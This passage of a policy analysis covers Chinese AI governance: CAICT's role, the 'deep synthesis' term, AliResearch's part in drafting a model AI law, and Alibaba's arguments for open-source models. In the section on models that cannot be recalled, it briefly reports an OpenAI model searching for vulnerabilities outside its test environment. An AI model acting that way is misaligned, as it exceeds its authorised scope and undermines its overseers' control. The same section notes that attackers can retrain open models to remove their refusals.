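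### How CAICT's influence differs

Tencent could offer regulators a term and an argument for using it, while CAICT could organise the committee that taught them about the technology and then offer companies tests and certificates. Sheehan describes the committee as a chance for the CAC to become familiar with deepfakes and try out possible rules. This gave CAICT far better access to regulators than Tencent is known to have had. Even so, the evidence that regulators adopted CAICT's ideas is weaker, because Sheehan does not trace any clause in the deep synthesis regulation specifically to the committee's work.

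This may be because influence like CAICT's is harder to trace in a legal text. You can search a regulation for the term "deep synthesis", but not for a regulator's understanding of what detection software can do, which could easily have affected more of the rule. CAICT's staff also keep working on the subject after a regulation is finished. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the 2019 committee, took charge of a new AIIA committee on AI safety and security in September 2023, and by December it had previewed a framework for managing AI risks.

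Zhang (2025), in *Navigating the In‐Between Space*, argues that CAICT gains influence as a "boundary broker" that connects officials, company staff and academics. Zhang describes these as different "communities of practice", groups of people who share a field of work and a way of doing it. Zhang also studies the Centre for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank at Tsinghua University, and finds that CISS and CAICT influence AI governance in subtly different ways because they are different types of organisation and have different relationships with the government.

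The theory fits the 2019 committee well but is less useful for measuring influence, because a broker can pass messages between companies and officials without changing what either side does. Evidence from two prominent think tanks also can't show how a typical one fares, and neither belongs to a company. A study that followed one company proposal through CAICT and into a rule would be much more informative about Tencent or Alibaba.

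CAICT's report of January 2026 shows the same methods at a larger scale. Its main proposal is a framework of management and technical measures for companies to use when developing, deploying and using models. To support this work, CAICT drafted a set of AI safety commitments through the AIIA in December 2024. Twenty-two companies have signed them, and in July 2025 18 companies published accounts of what they had done to keep them. The AIIA also runs a safety benchmark that covers content, data security and ethics, and CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems. CAICT also tests models for false statements, and reports rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that handle several kinds of media.

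CAICT complains in the report that the industry has no authoritative, shared system for testing safety. The complaint is fair, but CAICT runs such tests and would gain from more of them. CAICT also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for guidance and support, along with universities, a bank and two telecoms operators, and mentions Tencent and Alibaba as examples of companies that have set up bodies for AI safety governance. The companies that CAICT evaluates therefore help with its advice on how they should be governed. The acknowledgements name the companies rather than their research institutes, so they are not evidence that AliResearch or the Tencent Research Institute contributed.

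In October 2026 CAICT addressed a foreign audience in *中国的人工智能行业治理：理念、实践和意义* (2026), written with the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank. According to its summary, the paper aims to promote international exchange on AI rules. It sets out China's principles, institutions and practical experience and explains their significance for the world. Zhang had noted that these think tanks sometimes connect Chinese communities with international ones, but here CAICT acts more as an advocate for existing Chinese policy than as a go-between.

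### What became of "deep synthesis"

The term lost its central place within months. Tencent had coined it before "generative AI" was common in policy debates, and the CAC used the newer phrase for its 2023 rule, after ChatGPT's release. A different bureau of the CAC appears to have drafted that rule, which may have made the older term easier to drop.

The labelling rules that four agencies brought into force on 1 September 2025 keep half of the term in their title, which refers to "generated and synthetic content" (生成合成内容). They require labels on AI-made text, images and video, as Huanqiu's *拧紧AI生成内容“安全阀”* (2025) reported. Labels had been a legal duty in some form since the 2019 rule, but CAICT's January 2026 report found that a great deal of AI content on short-video platforms still carried none. Companies were using incompatible kinds of watermark, and the hidden data recording a file's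 origin often disappeared when someone compressed the file or moved it to another platform.

Officials and state media still use the full term, though not consistently. In December, People's Daily (2025) wrote of "artificial intelligence (AI), deep synthesis, and other emerging technologies", as if deep synthesis were separate from AI. In August 2026 the same newspaper carried Chen Zhimin's *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (2026), which lists recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI as technologies that China has addressed. A similar list in CAICT's January report includes recommendation algorithms and generative AI but not deep synthesis.

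The word "deepfake" also stayed in use. In September 2026 a think tank of the state news agency Xinhua published an article by two Fudan University researchers on the dangers of deepfakes. The university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance summarised it in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* (2026). The researchers used the word for harmful content, a narrower use than the one Tencent objected to in 2020. Tencent has since adopted simpler language. *Analysis of Legal Issues Related to Personalized Synthetic Content* (Diao, 2025), a presentation by a vice president of the company's legal department, discusses AI cover versions of songs under the heading "synthetic media technology".

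## AliResearch, the drafting of an AI law and the case for open-source models

Fu Hongyu, who directs AliResearch's AI Governance Center, co-wrote an expert draft of a Chinese AI law, a proposal by scholars and other specialists that has no legal force. It is the closest any known AliResearch work has come to legislation. Alibaba has a large stake in how a future law treats open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, because its Qwen models are among the most popular of them. Tencent's term "deep synthesis" ended up in a regulation, but the expert draft has had no equivalent chance because China still had no general AI law in late 2026.

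### Which draft Fu helped write

The University of Hong Kong gives the title of Fu's draft as "China's Artificial Intelligence Law (expert suggestion draft)". Two groups have published drafts with similar names. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was subtitled "expert suggestion draft" in 2023. A rival group of legal scholars called theirs a "draft for suggestions from scholars".

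The wording points to the academy's draft, and the author list makes that almost certain. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, lists Fu Hongyu among its 30 authors. The online record doesn't give anyone's employer, so a reader could easily assume they are all academics.

It is unclear when Fu joined. The first version credits the research group as a whole. The drafters of version 2.0 came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). If the company was Alibaba, which is unconfirmed, it helped draft the model law alongside those advisers.

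### Open source in the three versions

Version 1.0, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) translates into English, mentions open source only in an article on computing infrastructure. The article encourages universities, companies and others to build open-source platforms and communities, but it does not exempt their developers from the rest of the law.

Some duties in that version would be very awkward for a company that publishes its models. A developer that traces a safety problem to the research stage must suspend or take down the product until it fixes the problem. Developers of foundation models, the large general models that other products build on, must cut off anyone who severely breaks the law. Alibaba could do these things with a model that runs on its own servers, but not with one that people have already downloaded. The maximum fine for a serious breach is 50 million yuan or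 4% of the previous year's revenue.

The drafters added open-source provisions in version 2.0, in April 2024. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) quotes an economist who said the new text proposed open-source communities and guidelines for companies. It also reports that the academy launched the draft with the Internet Society of China and several universities.

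Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025, at a forum run by a research association of the China Law Society, according to Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法*. It recommends clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models and a stronger "safe harbour" to limit generative AI services' liability for infringement, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025). Zhou and colleagues also mention incentives for open source and a mechanism for checking whether laws still suit the technology. That mechanism resembles the agile governance Fu writes about.

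Alibaba would gain from all of this, since it trains open-source models and sells generative AI services. But it had no obvious reason to ask for other parts of version 3.0, which require licences for AI on a "negative list" of sensitive uses and add protections for whistleblowers and rights for users.

The rival draft is better evidence against crediting Fu with the open-source provisions, because it offered generous terms for open source a month before version 2.0 appeared and had no drafters from Alibaba. Six university academics and an engineer from CAICT wrote it, and it was published as *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). It would have the state promote open source and encourage companies to publish their code. It would also let any developer train on copyrighted data without permission or payment, as long as the use had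 a new purpose, did no unreasonable harm to the owner and named the source. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the draft would exempt some open-source models from many legal requirements.

The two groups also knew each other's work, so ideas could have passed in either direction. Zhou Hui, the first author of version 3.0, and several of the rival draft's authors contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a collection of short essays in a Beihang University journal. The journal's editors wrote that the drafts had helped make support for an AI law the mainstream academic view, though scholars still disagreed about the law's aims and rules.

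### Where the official law stands

The State Council announced in May 2023 that it would work toward an AI law, as DigiChina's *Forum: Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* recounts. In June 2025 representatives from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, proposed a law that would support innovation, classify risks and clarify companies' duties, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It is unclear how far official drafting has got since then.

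Fu's co-authorship is therefore good evidence of access to the scholars who write expert drafts, but weaker evidence of access to legislators. Nothing has been adopted yet. If an official draft appears, general support for open source will be weak evidence of Fu's influence, because both groups proposed it and the government already favours it. A fair-use rule specifically for training open-source models would be stronger evidence, since the rival draft's rule covered every developer.

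### Alibaba's governance reports

In December 2024 Alibaba released the *Large Model Technology Development and Governance Practice Report* with CESI, the state standards institute. This was the third year in a row that Alibaba had published research on AI governance, according to *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (Liu, 2024). The partners for the first two years are unconfirmed. Fu's list of publications includes *Sustainable Development and Governance of AI* and *Generative AI Development and Governance*, which may be the earlier reports.

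AliResearch probably contributed to the 2024 report, because Yuan Yuan, whom Liu names as the institute's director, explained the report's approach. The report examines computing power, algorithms and data, and proposes a way to develop each that would suit China. Yuan argued that synthetic (software-generated) data could help models get past their current limits and reduce security concerns.

Qian Lei, an Alibaba vice president, said at the same seminar that the company screens its training data, adds safety material during training and assesses each model before launch. Once a model is in use, Alibaba puts external guardrails around it and inspects it daily.

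The partnership with CESI matters more than these fairly ordinary measures. Under agile governance, company practice can shape standards, so a joint report gives Alibaba a chance to present its own practice as the one to copy. It is not known whether any of Alibaba's practice was adopted in a standard.

In April 2026 ModelScope, another Alibaba-linked body, made a much more forceful case for open source in *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026), which it issued through the think tank programme of the World Internet Conference. Alibaba founded ModelScope, a site for sharing AI models, in 2022 with a committee of the China Computer Federation. ModelScope describes itself in the report as neutral and non-profit, but its research partners included Alibaba's own model laboratory, and a case study in the report calls Qwen the undisputed leader among the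 world's open-source models.

ModelScope argues that open source is the best route to AI safety because many people can test a model, share safety tools and see how the model works. It cites DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model from another Chinese company. The security firm HiddenLayer tested the model and found weaknesses, including one that ModelScope says all reasoning models share, the risk of leaking information through their written reasoning. Such testing is a real benefit of openness, but the other DeepSeek example is much weaker. Another firm, Wiz, found an exposed DeepSeek database containing sensitive information, which it could equally have found at a company that published nothing.

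The report's survey, which has more than 10,000 responses, also needs to be read with care. ModelScope reports that a "striking" 96% of developers are clearly willing to release their own improvements, but only 46% were "very willing". Another 36% would do so under certain conditions and 15% in return for incentives. The survey also reached respondents through an open-source site, so they were likely to favour open source already.

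Two details might link the report to AliResearch. A Yuan Yuan sits on its editorial board, and the report calls AI safety a "public good", much like the title of Fu's *AI Security as A Global Public Good*. But these details aren't enough to credit the institute, because the board list gives no affiliations, the name is common, and people at Alibaba could easily have picked up the phrase from one another.

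Alibaba Cloud co-organised Fudan University's forum on global AI governance in July 2026, according to China Science Daily, but there is no evidence that AliResearch took part. Ding Yu, who runs an Alibaba business called Qoder, described how Qoder builds in security and argued that companies should design safety into the architecture of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. A Shanghai industry official, a minister from Cameroon and a UN under-secretary-general also took part. The forum gave Alibaba Cloud access to officials and an opportunity to advertise a product.

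### Fu's case for open-source models

Fu set out a position on open source to reporters in Chengdu on 25 July 2026, during a series of digital events held by APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. National Business Daily reported the interview.

Fu described Chinese regulation as agile governance with clear red lines for companies. Rules apply both to models and to services close to the user. Fu compared governance to a seat belt in a speeding car.

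Fu opposed uniform, top-down rules for the Asia-Pacific region and argued that economies should first build basic capacity and close the digital divide, then coordinate safety standards. This is reasonable for countries with little AI to regulate. It would also let Chinese companies win customers before any common rules exist. Singapore's national AI programme has already chosen Qwen as the basis for a Southeast Asian language model, according to ModelScope.

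Fu's main economic argument was that open-source models weaken monopolies. Small firms can adapt them cheaply, and a start-up that gets ahead in one capability can end a large technology company's dominance. The argument is persuasive, since a firm that has downloaded a Qwen model can keep using it even if Alibaba raises its prices or becomes a competitor.

But Fu also said that the winners in AI would be companies that coordinate computing infrastructure, models and applications, and Alibaba sells all three. Giving away a model attracts developers, who then need computing power. Alibaba Cloud aims to be the "water, electricity, and fuel" of the AI era, according to Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. Open-source models could therefore reduce concentration among model developers while increasing it in cloud computing. Fu did not address this in the reported interview.

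Alibaba has a large interest in open-source models. In December 2024 Liu reported more than 100 million downloads of the company's open-source models and over 80,000 models derived from them. Bo (2026) reports in *斯坦福报告:阿里位列2025年AI贡献榜第三名* that by April 2026 Alibaba had released more than 400 Qwen models, with a billion downloads and 200,000 derivatives.

It's also unclear how long Alibaba will keep releasing open models. A start-up can keep using the version it has, but it depends on Alibaba for a better one. Alibaba said in 2024 that it was committed to releasing models of every size and type. In 2026 some Chinese laboratories began keeping their newest models' parameters private, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, which cites a prediction that they could not afford to keep giving expensive models away. Bo reported that more open Qwen models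 were coming, but it is unconfirmed which of Alibaba's newest models were open by late 2026.

### Models that nobody can recall

Fu also argued that open-source models could aid cyber defence. An OpenAI model had recently searched for vulnerabilities outside its test environment, which Fu took as a sign that AI could give attackers an advantage. Fu called for stronger defence and said Chinese open-source models had shown promise for protecting network infrastructure. National Business Daily gives no test results to support this.

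The argument is plausible but incomplete. A power company can run a downloaded model on its own network without sending sensitive data to a supplier. But attackers can download the same model and retrain it to remove its refusals, and nobody can take it back from them.

Alibaba's own safeguards show how much control a company gives up by releasing a model. A downloaded copy keeps the effects of data screening and safety training, at least until someone trains them away, but it loses the external guardrails and daily inspections. ModelScope offers guardrail models for download, which will help careful developers but won't stop malicious ones. Alibaba's other example of open-source safety, the agent software OpenClaw, has the same gap. Its developers fixed many flaws that users had found, but a patch protects only people who choose to install it.

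Alibaba's researchers could reply that outsiders need access to a model to find its flaws, and that many of the 400 Qwen models are presumably too weak to do much harm. The first point is weaker than it looks, because open-source models often reveal less than the name suggests. Published parameters let outsiders test a model but don't show what the developer trained it on. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) reported that Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, said "open weights" would be a more accurate term. The second point supports exempting only the weak models.

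European law makes roughly this distinction. *Position* (2025), a paper on the research exemptions in the EU's AI Act, explains that the Act exempts free and open-source AI, but not high-risk systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the software researcher Kazeeva, however, the Act never precisely defines the systems it exempts. The legal scholar Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects special treatment altogether, comparing it to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits. Choi argues that giving something away does not excuse the harm it causes.

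A Chinese exemption with no capability limit would be especially valuable to Alibaba because it has released so many models. The companies that build on them may not get the same protection. Just Security, an American legal publication, expects China to impose stricter liability on services that modify open-source models for commercial use. If courts hold those companies responsible and the law exempts the original developer, the small firms in Fu's argument would carry much of the legal risk.

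### Why official support is weak evidence of influence

China's leaders have their own reasons for supporting open source. Xi Jinping repeated the commitment at the World AI Conference, according to DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* argues that open-source models help Beijing extend its AI strategy abroad, especially in countries without advanced AI of their own. Alibaba may therefore be following government policy as much as shaping it when Fu praises these models.

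Alibaba can also reach officials more directly than through its research institute. Wang Jian sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, and praised open source in an interview during its 2026 session. Even if Alibaba influenced the policy, AliResearch might have had little to do with it.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 in September 2026, with updated risk categories and revised safety measures, according to Xu (2026) in *从Agent到机器人，乌镇探讨AI治理中国方案*. The framework could provide a test of the case for open-source models, but Xu's description does not make clear whether it treats open release mainly as a risk or as a safeguard.

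### Wen Jia on trust and regulation

Wen Jia, Alibaba's president of public affairs, put more emphasis on strict regulation than Fu had. Speaking at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, she asked why anyone would give an AI agent their bank account and password. She answered with the history of Alipay, the payment service Alibaba started. Alipay had won some trust by holding a buyer's money until the seller delivered, but Wen argued that the Chinese public's real trust was in the government's ability to regulate mobile payments.

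The argument is a good one, though a company's chief of public affairs has obvious reasons to praise the government at a conference that the premier had opened. It doesn't contradict Fu's argument, since agile governance also includes red lines. Strict rules on money and data can help a large company sell a new service by making customers less afraid of it. Complying with them also costs small competitors proportionally more.

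Wen's example is harder to reconcile with open-source models. Payment regulation works because officials know which company holds the money and can inspect or punish it. They could supervise an agent in much the same way if it ran on Alibaba's servers. But if someone downloads Qwen, removes its safeguards and runs it at home, the regulator may not know who that person is.
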